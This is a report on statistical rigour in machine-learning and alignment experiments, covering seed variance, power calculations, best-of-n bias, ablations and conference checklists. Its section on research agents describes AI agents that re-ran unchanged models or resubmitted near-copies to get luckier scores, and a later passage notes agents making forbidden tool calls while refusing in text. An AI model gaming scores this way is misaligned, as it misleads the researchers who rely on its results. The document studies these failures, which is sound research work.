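Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured a standard deviation of 4.4 points in their Greek experiment. From this they calculated that detecting a 6.3-point gain takes about 11 seeds per arm, and a 3.2-point gain about 40. They lacked the resources for either. Their formula assumes the standard deviation is known. A t-test accounts for estimating it from the same runs, and needs about one more run per arm.

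Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. Verma gives figures for 80% power, which replaces 1.28 with 0.84 in the formula. If σ is 5 points, detecting a 5-point gain takes 16 seeds per arm, a 3-point gain takes 44 and a 2-point gain takes 99. Verma also warns that σ has to be the spread between runs with different seeds. Using the fluctuation between checkpoints of one run, or the sampling error of the test, would give a meaningless count.

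The table applies the formula at 90% power to standard deviations from experiments described earlier.

| Experiment | σ (points) | Seeds per arm for a 5-point gain | Seeds per arm for a 2-point gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 8B model, AlpacaEval 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 2 |
| IPO or SimPO, same model and test | 3.6 | 11 | 69 |
| Greek reasoning, fine-tuned Qwen | 4.4 | 17 | 102 |
| Arithmetic with correct rewards, OLMo-2 from the end of pre-training | 13.7 | 158 | 987 |

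The run counts of one and two in the top row are enough only if you already know σ, which takes several runs to estimate.

Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With three runs per arm and a σ of 4.4, a difference has to reach about 7 points to be significant. If the true gain is 3.2 points, any significant gain will be at least twice its true size.

*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026), a study of how unequally a speech recognition model treats groups of speakers, recommends a threshold of 1.96 × √2 × σ, or 2.77σ, for the difference between two single runs, where σ is the standard deviation across runs. With σ at 4.4, the two runs would have to differ by more than 12 points.

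Reducing σ, the standard deviation between seeds, can take less compute than adding runs. In one of Verma's comparisons, runs with 4-bit weights had about a third of the standard deviation of BF16 runs, which cut the number of seeds needed from 56 to about 7. However, the result then applies to 4-bit training, which may not be what the researcher wanted to study. Using a larger test set helps less. When Ginjala and colleagues expanded their accent test from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the interval for item sampling error became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22.

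### Uncertain spreads and collapsed runs

Researchers usually estimate σ from a few runs. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for σ after three runs is about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate. The number of seeds needed is much more uncertain than σ because the formula squares σ. The table shows the resulting range in the number of seeds for the 6.3-point gain if the estimate of σ is 4.4 points.

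| Runs used to estimate σ | 95% interval for σ, as a multiple of the estimate | Seeds per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 3 to about 400 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 4 to 85 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 5 to 35 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 6 to 22 |

A pilot with three runs can show that σ is not negligible, but it isn't enough to plan a study. Even with six runs, Ginjala and colleagues describe their seed counts as accurate only to an order of magnitude. The counts also changed by more than a factor of two when the team trained on 960 hours of speech instead of 460, so a value of σ from another set-up may be badly wrong.

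Occasional collapses break the assumption of normal scores. Suppose healthy runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, but one run in ten loses 20 points. The overall standard deviation is then 6.1 points. Three pilot runs would include no collapse 73% of the time, and the researcher would then estimate σ at about 1 point. For a 3-point gain, the formula would give 3 seeds per arm when 87 are needed.

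An average is a poor summary when some runs collapse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) uses the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores and so varies less. But it also discards the collapsed runs, which may matter most for a safety claim. Reporting the collapse rate separately avoids this, but showing that a method lowers the rate from 30% to 10% would take about 80 runs per arm at 90% power.

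### Bounds on failures that no run has shown

If none of n runs fails, the true failure rate could still be well above zero. The upper end of the 95% interval is the rate r at which a clean record would have only a 2.5% chance:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.025

| Runs without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 71% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 8 | 37% |
| 20 | 17% |
| 72 | 5% |

Eight clean runs are therefore compatible with a method that fails more than a third of the time.

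The same formula works for answers from one model, where large samples are easy to collect. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found no Greek reasoning in 1,000 traces from the untuned Qwen model and used the approximation 3/n to put an upper limit of 0.3% on its rate. That limit applies only to the set of weights they sampled. Likewise, a thousand harmless answers from one fine-tuned model put no limit on how often repeating the same fine-tuning would produce a harmful model.

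### Paired seeds and resampling

Pairing runs across arms can reduce the number needed. The researcher matches each run in one arm with a run in the other that has the same starting checkpoint, data order and other random choices, then analyses the differences within pairs. If the paired scores have a correlation of ρ, the number of seeds needed per arm is multiplied by 1 − ρ. With ρ at 0.5, the 6.3-point gain needs about 6 seeds per arm instead of 11.

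ρ depends on the outcome being measured. Ginjala and colleagues trained their model with three seeds at each of three levels of audio compression. On their main measure, the gap in error rates between ethnic groups, the seed explained 85.3% of the variation and compression 8.3%. A seed that gave a large gap at one level therefore tended to give one at the others, and the figures imply a ρ of about 0.9. For a similar measure comparing age groups, the implied ρ is only about 0.3. All runs started from the same weights, which probably raised ρ. In reinforcement learning, small differences between the arms can grow during training, so runs with the same seed may soon have little in common.

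*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) uses paired seeds to compare DPO models and bases its main test on the differences between paired runs. According to the paper, resampling the prompts measures uncertainty only for the models already trained and cannot replace a comparison across seeds.

A bootstrap can cover the uncertainty from both the runs and the test questions. The researcher draws runs at random with replacement within each arm, or draws whole pairs if the arms share seeds. The next step is to draw test questions with replacement, using the same questions for both arms, and recalculate the difference. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Related questions should stay together, just as Ginjala and colleagues drew each speaker with all of that speaker's recordings.

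The bootstrap needs more than a few runs. Agarwal and colleagues tested their version, which resamples runs separately for each task, against 200 runs of one agent. The intervals were too narrow with 3 runs and good from about 10. With 3 runs, resampling understates the variance of the mean by a third on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives an interval based on the t distribution, the mean plus or minus t × s ÷ √n, where s is the estimated standard deviation and n is the number of runs. The multiplier t is 4.30 for 3 runs and 2.26 for 10, which widens the interval when there are few runs.

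### Varying more than the seed

Repeated runs often share choices that could have been different, such as the data split or the round of tuning. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2021) measured the effect of such choices on five tasks, with models no larger than BERT. They varied one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each. Drawing a different sample of the data usually caused the most variation. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and repeating the hyperparameter search caused about as much as changing the starting weights.

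Runs that share some of these choices have correlated errors, like the members of a reward model ensemble. If each run has variance σ² and the correlation between runs is ρ, the variance of their mean never falls below ρσ², however many runs the researcher adds. Their mean is therefore at most as precise as the mean of 1/ρ independent runs. When Bouthillier and colleagues varied only the starting weights, even 100 runs were at most about as precise as two independent ones. When they varied everything except the tuning, the precision was much closer to that of fully independent runs in most of the tasks. A hundred of these runs took 21 hours, while repeating the tuning for each run took 1,070 hours.

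They also simulated how often different rules reach the wrong conclusion. Comparing single runs declared a winner in about 10% of cases with no real difference and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. Their preferred rule compares methods A and B across pairs of runs, and declares A better if the share of pairs it wins is clearly above 50% and could plausibly be 75% or more. With 50 pairs, this rule declared a winner in about 5% of cases with no real difference and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements. If scores are normally distributed, a 75% share corresponds to a difference of 0.95σ, or about 4.2 points in the Greek experiment.

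### Picking the best run

If five runs differ only by chance, the best lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above their mean. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, a researcher who compares the best of five runs of a new method with one run of an identical old method will see an average gain of 5.1 points.

| Runs to choose from | Average lead of the best run over the mean, in standard deviations |
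|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 150 | 2.65 |

Assuming that results are normally distributed underestimates how many runs are needed when a few runs do extremely well. Mao and colleagues trained the same checkpoint 16 times with random rewards. The best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was 4.5 points.

Rerunning the winner with new seeds and reporting the mean of the new runs removes the bias. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a system that follows this procedure, with a language model designing control experiments. The system first runs a fixed baseline with several seeds to measure the noise. It then screens ideas with one run each and retrains the best one with new seeds. The main result is the mean of these new runs, and an improvement counts only if it clearly exceeds the noise.

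### Research agents that choose favourable seeds

AI agents now run many alignment experiments, and they can try far more seeds than a person would. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents work on training a strong model with labels from a weak one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and a score of 1 meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct labels. The agents reached 0.97, while two of the researchers reached 0.23 after a week of tuning earlier methods.

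The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next generation. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' leading methods on Anthropic's production system, it gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Lucky seeds may not be the reason for the small gain, since they suspect they failed to extract a strong enough signal from the base model.

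In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents propose 1,601 methods against ten problems such as deception and sycophancy. A monitor flagged 39 methods as cheating, and 26 of those were re-runs of an unchanged model to get a luckier score. Only one re-run reached the top three for its problem, and the team included none of the flagged methods in its results.

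Choosing the best of many results inflates its score, even when the search is honest. Chen and colleagues note that each agent result is the best of about 150 and is therefore biased upwards. To limit this bias, they chose among the leading methods using a benchmark hidden from the agents, then tested the chosen methods in automated conversations that weren't used in the selection. These methods beat the untrained models on almost every problem and conversation length, which luck in the original search can't explain.

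Telling an agent what the researcher wants may not stop it from repeatedly submitting nearly the same thing. *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about experiments at Arcadia Impact, describes an agent that judged its hidden test to be mostly noise and then submitted more than ten near-copies of one configuration. A reader replied with a similar case, in which Claude was told that only a separate, unseen test counted, but its last 13 submissions were variations of one algorithm with different seeds.

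*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), however, reviewed the code and model calls from two projects and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with more marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results, although 7 of 11 people asked had expected the agent to cherry-pick. The difference may be because these agents wrote papers, while those in the other studies competed for a score.

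Readers can rarely tell from a finished report how its results were selected. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents different personas and had them analyse the same data. The agents often reached opposite conclusions, yet 86% of their reports passed an AI review of their methods, and 78% were passed by a majority of human experts. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that typical systems keep no record of discarded comparisons. Researchers can instead fix their choices beforehand, including seed values, how to combine runs and when to exclude one (*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, 2026).

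### Equal tuning and scores by budget

Tuning is also a selection among noisy scores, so the best score depends on how many configurations a researcher tries. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Show Your Work* that papers report the expected best validation score for every budget up to the one actually used. If a random search has produced a list of scores, the expected best of n trials is:

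Σ v × (P(score ≤ v)ⁿ − P(score < v)ⁿ)

The sum runs over the distinct scores v, and P is the share of the list that meets the condition. For scores of 60, 62, 65, 70 and 71, the expected best is 65.6 with one trial and 68.0 with two. The calculation reuses the scores from the search, so it needs no extra training.

This estimate is slightly too low because the formula can count the same trial twice. In the example, averaging the better score over all ten pairs of different trials gives 68.6. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed this bias in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, derived an unbiased estimator, and found that bootstrap intervals for the original estimator were poor.

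Which method scores best can depend on the tuning budget. On a sentiment task, Dodge and colleagues found that logistic regression had the higher expected score for up to 10 trials, while a small neural network was better with more. A paper that reported only the result after 50 trials would lead a reader who can run only five to choose the worse model. In another comparison, one method of representing words did best with budgets under two hours, a second with budgets between about six hours and a day, and a third with larger budgets such as ten days.

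In a fair comparison, the researcher gives every arm the same number of tuning trials or the same compute, and widens the search range when the best setting lies at its edge. They choose settings, checkpoints and layers on validation data, then train the chosen configuration with seeds that were not used in the search, and evaluate only those runs on the test data. If they resume tuning after seeing the test scores, the test data has become validation data, and the claim must be checked on new test data.

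### Ablations and the explanations they exclude

More seeds make a difference more certain but don't explain it. Each ablation in the table excludes a different explanation.

| Ablation | What the researcher does | Explanation it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | Adds or removes a single component | Another change made at the same time caused the gain |
| Matched compute | Equalizes training steps, data, generated tokens and judge queries | The new method simply trained longer or had more attempts |
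| Tuned simple baseline | Gives an established method the same tuning budget | The competitor was badly set up |
| Placebo | Keeps the procedure but uses random rewards, harmless data or random features | Any training or intervention of this kind has the same effect |
| Second codebase | Repeats the comparison in independently written code | A default setting or a bug caused the gain |

Removing one component at a time can mislead if two components do the same job, because removing either one changes nothing and both look useless. Training all four combinations of the two shows that they overlap, but detecting their interaction takes twice as many runs per combination as detecting an equally large difference between two configurations.

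Every ablated version needs its own tuning. A learning rate chosen for the complete method may be wrong once a component is removed, and the lower score then reflects the bad setting as well as the missing component. Tuning each version takes more compute, so researchers often run fewer seeds. Chen and colleagues ran each version of their agent system once and call the results only suggestive. Removing the shared forum lowered the result from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the literature review lowered it from 29.4% to 20.7%. The two starting figures differ by 6.1 points, about the same as the 6.2 points the forum seemed to contribute.

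A placebo control can overturn a plausible explanation with little extra work. Kirouane and Petrocheilos selected 15,607 training examples by how much real reasoning they showed, and predicted that these would beat a random selection by more than 2 points. The selected examples scored 69.5, the random ones 69.0, and the full set of 62,562 also 69.5. A placebo can also support a claim. In later reinforcement learning, the share of answers without the requested final line fell from 24% to 2.5%, but it did not change in a control with random rewards.

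Replication does not expose a flaw that every run shares. In the same project, all 12 fine-tuned arms lost accuracy on commonsense questions, by 3.0 points on average. When the team repeated the questions with a more constrained answer format, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points. The original format had hidden an ability that the models still had.

### When repeating a run costs too much

A frontier developer may reasonably object that nobody can train its largest model 11 times, but with fewer runs, only larger differences can be detected reliably. With three runs per arm and σ at 4.4, the formula gives about 12 points as the smallest difference detectable with 90% power. With a t-test, the smallest is about 16 points.

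Repeating the experiment on smaller models takes less compute and can expose a method that works only with lucky seeds. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, which is some evidence that such results carry over to larger models. Frontier models are much larger still, and the effect or σ could change at that scale.

A small run may also show no unsafe behavior only because the agent is too weak to produce it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) used 768 to 3,072 training steps to repeat a test of a method for preventing reward hacking, while the original used about a million. The runs with a learned approval signal showed no reward hacking, but the paper warns that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. A small replication of a safety result therefore needs a control arm in which the unsafe behavior does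 occur.

For many alignment claims, it is reasonable to repeat only the fine-tuning stage, which usually takes a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining. Both arms can start from the same model, so much of its influence cancels out in the comparison, but the conclusion then covers only that model. In unlearning experiments, the results of some methods varied far more between starting models than between repeated unlearning runs on one of them.

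If even that is impossible, the developer can state that the result comes from a single run. This is often enough for deciding whether to release a model. Bouthillier and colleagues say that their framework does not apply to finished models, where the test data are the only remaining source of variation. The developer can then claim that this model refuses more harmful requests than the previous one, but not that the new training method is the reason.

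### One claim judged step by step

In an invented example, a team adds a penalty to DPO that suppresses a "harm direction" in an 8B model's activations. The team reports that the share of harmful requests the model fulfils fell from 18% to 12%, based on 1,000 requests and one run per method.

The 6-point gap between these two models is very unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard error from the choice of requests is about 1.6 points. But the claim is about the penalty rather than these two models, and the team's logs show that 12% was the best result from five seeds. The other four scored 14%, 15%, 16% and 18%. The mean is 15%, which halves the gain, and the standard deviation across seeds is 2.2 points. The team also tried 40 configurations of the new method, all tuned on the test requests, but ran DPO only once, with default settings.

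A second team wants to detect a 3-point difference. With σ at 2.2, the formula gives 12 runs per arm, and the team adds one for the t-test. Because the estimate of σ comes from only five runs, the true value could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.4, so the team plans to check the spread again afterwards. Before training starts, it names the comparison with ordinary DPO as the main test. It also adds a placebo arm, in which the penalty suppresses a random direction. Each arm gets 40 tuning trials on separate requests, the same number of training steps and 13 new seeds.

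| Arm | Harmful requests fulfilled | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, tuned | 17.2% | 2.6 |
| Penalty on a random direction | 15.6% | 2.5 |
| Penalty on the harm direction | 14.8% | 2.4 |

The harm penalty beats ordinary DPO by 2.4 points, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 4.4. Resampling the requests as well as the runs gives a wider interval, from 0.2 to 4.6. The gain is probably real, but less than half the published 6 points.

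The placebo, a random direction, produced 1.6 of the 2.4 points, and the remaining 0.8 has an interval from −1.2 to 2.8. The data therefore give no good reason to think that the harm direction matters.

In a second codebase, with three runs per arm, the harm penalty scored 1.9 points higher than ordinary DPO. So few runs can't confirm an effect of this size, but they would probably have exposed a bug that changed the result by 10 points. None of the 13 main runs with the harm penalty collapsed, but the true collapse rate could still be as high as 25%.

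The check took 165 training runs, 120 of them for tuning, compared with 46 runs in the original study. The results support the claim that DPO with this penalty makes this model fulfil slightly fewer harmful requests. Testing whether the harm direction adds 0.8 points over a random direction would take about 205 runs per arm.

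## What checklists, model reports and regulators ask for now

NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires a checklist with every paper and rejects papers without one before review. One question is whether the paper reports error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for its main claims. The first team in the invented DPO example reported the best of its five seeds, but it could still have answered "Yes" by giving the 1.6-point standard error from the choice of requests and naming that source.

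### What NeurIPS asks for

Authors answer each question with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and add a sentence or two of justification, which reviewers can read. The table summarizes the questions about repeated runs, tuning and code.

| Topic | What authors should report | What they can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Error bars | The source of variation, such as the starting weights or the data split, and the method of calculation | The number of training runs |
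| Hyperparameters | The settings and how the authors chose them | The number of configurations tried for each method |
| Compute | The amount for each run, and whether the project used more than the paper describes, for example in failed experiments | How many runs failed and how they scored |
| Code | The exact commands and software environment, if the authors release code | Usually the code itself |

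NeurIPS accepts "No" as a checklist answer if the authors justify it, and its example of a good reason is that error bars would take too much compute. A "No" is generally not grounds for rejection. NeurIPS is stricter about whether a paper gives enough information to reproduce its main results, and warns that reviewers will not look kindly on a "No" to that question. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main language processing conferences, also accepts a negative answer with a justification.

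### How authors answer

Several papers on training language models answer "No" to the question about error bars. Cagnasso, Belilovsky and Oyallon (2026), in *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining*, describe single runs as "common practice in LLM pre-training", because repeating a full run often costs too much. Instead, they tested whether the same trends appeared with different model sizes and numbers of machines. This is a reasonable partial substitute, since a new method that was only as good as an old one would have a 1 in 256 chance of winning eight out of eight independent comparisons chosen in advance. But consistent trends don't show how much any single result would change with another seed.

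Other justifications are less informative. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, cites its limited budget and adds that its evaluation resembles that of influential earlier papers. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) says that skipping repeated training is common for large-scale agents and that repeated evaluations gave consistent results. That consistency shows only that the finished models were stable. *SHARP* (2025) gives no reason and just restates that the tables have no error bars.

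A "Yes" can also apply to only part of a paper. Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) answered "Yes" for *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* because they had repeated some representative experiments with three training seeds. They state that their full grids of results come from single runs. In one grid, their method beat ordinary fine-tuning in 11 of 12 combinations of Qwen model and dataset, but some of the gains were below one point, so the overall pattern is more convincing than the smallest gains.

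*Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) reports the average over three seeds and each method's best result, but not the spread between seeds. Comparing best results favours methods that vary more. If two methods had the same true average and each was run three times, the best result of one with a standard deviation of 4 points would on average be about 2.5 points higher than that of one with a standard deviation of 1 point.

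*Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) gives an informative answer. It explains that each seed redraws the data, the splits and the randomness in training, and that the intervals come from resampling the seeds. It also reports that its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in only 90.0% of simulations with 50 seeds and 93.3% with 200.

### Error bars that cover only the test questions

NeurIPS lets authors choose which source of variation their error bars cover. *PaperCritic* (2026) reports a single training run of a 4-billion-parameter model that reviews scientific papers, and computes intervals by resampling the 100 test papers. The model scored 5.8 points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with an interval from −0.8 to 12.6. Its lead over Claude Opus 5 and three other models was statistically significant. Because the intervals leave out variation between training runs, they support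 claims about the finished model but not about the training recipe.

*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports a significant result that disappeared after retraining. The team first fine-tuned a 7B model once on each of four amounts of data. Increasing the data from 2,000 to 2,348 examples lowered the error score by 0.010, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.020. The team then retrained at all four sizes with three new seeds. The best size was 2,600 examples for two of the four seeds, 2,348 for one and 2,000 for the other. The original run with 2,600 examples was the best of all 16, but the three new runs at that size were worse on average than those with 2,000. A paper that stopped after the first four runs could have answered "Yes" on the NeurIPS checklist with correctly calculated intervals.

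### How often papers report uncertainty

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most of these papers compare finished models, so even those that used such methods may not have repeated any training.

In an older count of seed use, *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) examined 85 language processing papers that mentioned both random seeds and neural networks, and found that 24 used a single fixed seed. The search missed papers that never mention seeds, so single-seed results were probably more common than that. Neither count measures how many current alignment papers repeat their training runs.

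It is also unclear how much checklists change behaviour. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that when NeurIPS introduced its first checklist in 2019, authors said error bars did not apply to 36% of submissions. In 34% of responses, reviewers said the checklist answers had helped them evaluate the submission.

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) compared trends before and after five conferences introduced checklists. All five checklists cover open code, but code sharing grew faster afterwards only at IJCAI. The other checklists may still have had an effect, because growth might have slowed without them.

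Estimates of code sharing also vary. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) puts the share of papers with public code at around 50%, but cites another study of three 2024 conferences that found 20%. Some of the links it detected were dead or led to other people's tools, and many papers released training code without the trained weights.

### Rollout cards

A rollout is the record of one attempt by an AI agent at a task. Masters and colleagues, who audited how 50 repositories handle failed runs, propose that researchers publish these records as "rollout cards" instead of scores alone. A card includes the task, the agent's messages and tool calls, the results the environment returned, the timing and any failures. It also includes the rule used to score the record and a list of what that rule left out.

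Other researchers can use the records to apply a different scoring rule without running the agent again, as Masters and colleagues did with data that other teams had released.

| Benchmark | Change in the scoring rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | Leave out missing answers instead of counting them as failures | The gap between two systems shrinks from 15.6 to 13.3 points |
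| τ-bench (tool use) | Check the agent's sequence of actions instead of the final state of the database | Scores change by up to 16.9 points, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places |
| MLE-bench (machine learning competitions) | Require a gold medal instead of an above-median result | The pass rate falls from 34.2% to 13.3% |
| HumanEval and GPQA (short answers and code) | Use a different script to run the test or extract answers | Scores change by 1 point or less |

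The team also listed 37 cases where two codebases or conventions gave different success rates, costs or timings for comparable work. For example, one tracing standard counts stored input tokens twice as heavily as Anthropic's accounting does.

Full records can also reveal unsafe behaviour that a score misses. In one released dataset, 4,855 agent responses were classed as safe based on their text. In 1,002 of them (20.6%), the agent had made a forbidden tool call, nearly always while refusing the request in writing.

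Rollout cards do not solve training variance. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that the cards cannot prevent selective reporting. If the first team in the DPO example had published a card for its best model, readers could have regraded all 1,000 answers but would not have learned about the other four seeds or the 40 configurations.

### Model reports and regulation

Developers' reports on new models also measure different kinds of noise. The standard deviations in the *Jais 3* report cover only decoding noise. Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon compares training with and without pressure on the written reasoning, which is close to an ablation, but it does not estimate training variance.

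Repetition is more practical for small components, such as Google's misuse probes with their 100 seeds per type, than for Gemini itself.

Developers can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to rigorous model evaluations with internal validity (the result does not come from a flaw in the test), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility (others can obtain it again). All three are properties of an evaluation, so a developer can meet them by carefully testing one finished model. The Code does not specify how many training runs are needed to support a claim that a mitigation works.

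That focus makes sense for a regulator, whose main concern is the model people will use. But it leaves a gap when a developer claims that a future model will be safe because it will be trained with the same method, since that claim is about the method.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits start in 2028, so nobody yet knows whether auditors will ask how many training runs support a claim about a safety method.

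### Should rules name a number of runs?

Some results are convincing after a single run. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) trained a tutoring model once per condition, without fixing the seed. The model's behaviour collapsed in 100% of cases for every size of trainable add-on, and again on 200 new cases. The paper notes that small differences between the sizes could be chance, but a lucky seed is a poor explanation for a total collapse in every run. Requiring ten runs per condition would have wasted compute here.

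Verma also defends some single-seed results, such as a measurement that varied by only about 1.6 percentage points across sampling temperatures, but does not defend a 2-point gain from reinforcement learning. The defence works best for claims about the finished model, because stable results across temperatures do not show what a second training run would produce.

Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, objects to the NeurIPS rules more broadly. He sees statistics as a set of arbitrary rules for approving things, which makes sense for medicines, and says nobody has explained how the error-bar rules improve machine learning research. He asks why, if he runs his code ten times, readers should care whether he handled the normal approximation properly. The complaint is fair for the checklist's finer points, such as when to prefer a two-sigma error bar, but it doesn't justify hiding the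 number of runs.

A fixed minimum would also be too low for many claims. With the seed variation measured for IPO and SimPO, detecting a 2-point gain takes 69 runs per arm, so a paper could satisfy a three-seed rule and still have little evidence. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) instead asks researchers to justify their number of repetitions, for example with a power analysis. The advice is about variation in model outputs, but it would work equally well for training runs.

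Reporting the number of runs takes no extra compute. The *Reproducibility Checklist* for NAACL 2021, a language processing conference, asked for the exact number of training and evaluation runs whenever a result involved several experiments. It also asked for the range searched for each hyperparameter and the criterion for choosing the final value. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* says that ticking a box is no substitute for giving the actual values.

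A general rule on rigour could require the same disclosure without setting a minimum. The first team in the DPO example would then have had to report that it ran its own method five times and ordinary DPO once, and that it tried 40 configurations of its own method and one of ordinary DPO. Readers could have seen from those four numbers that the comparison was unfair.
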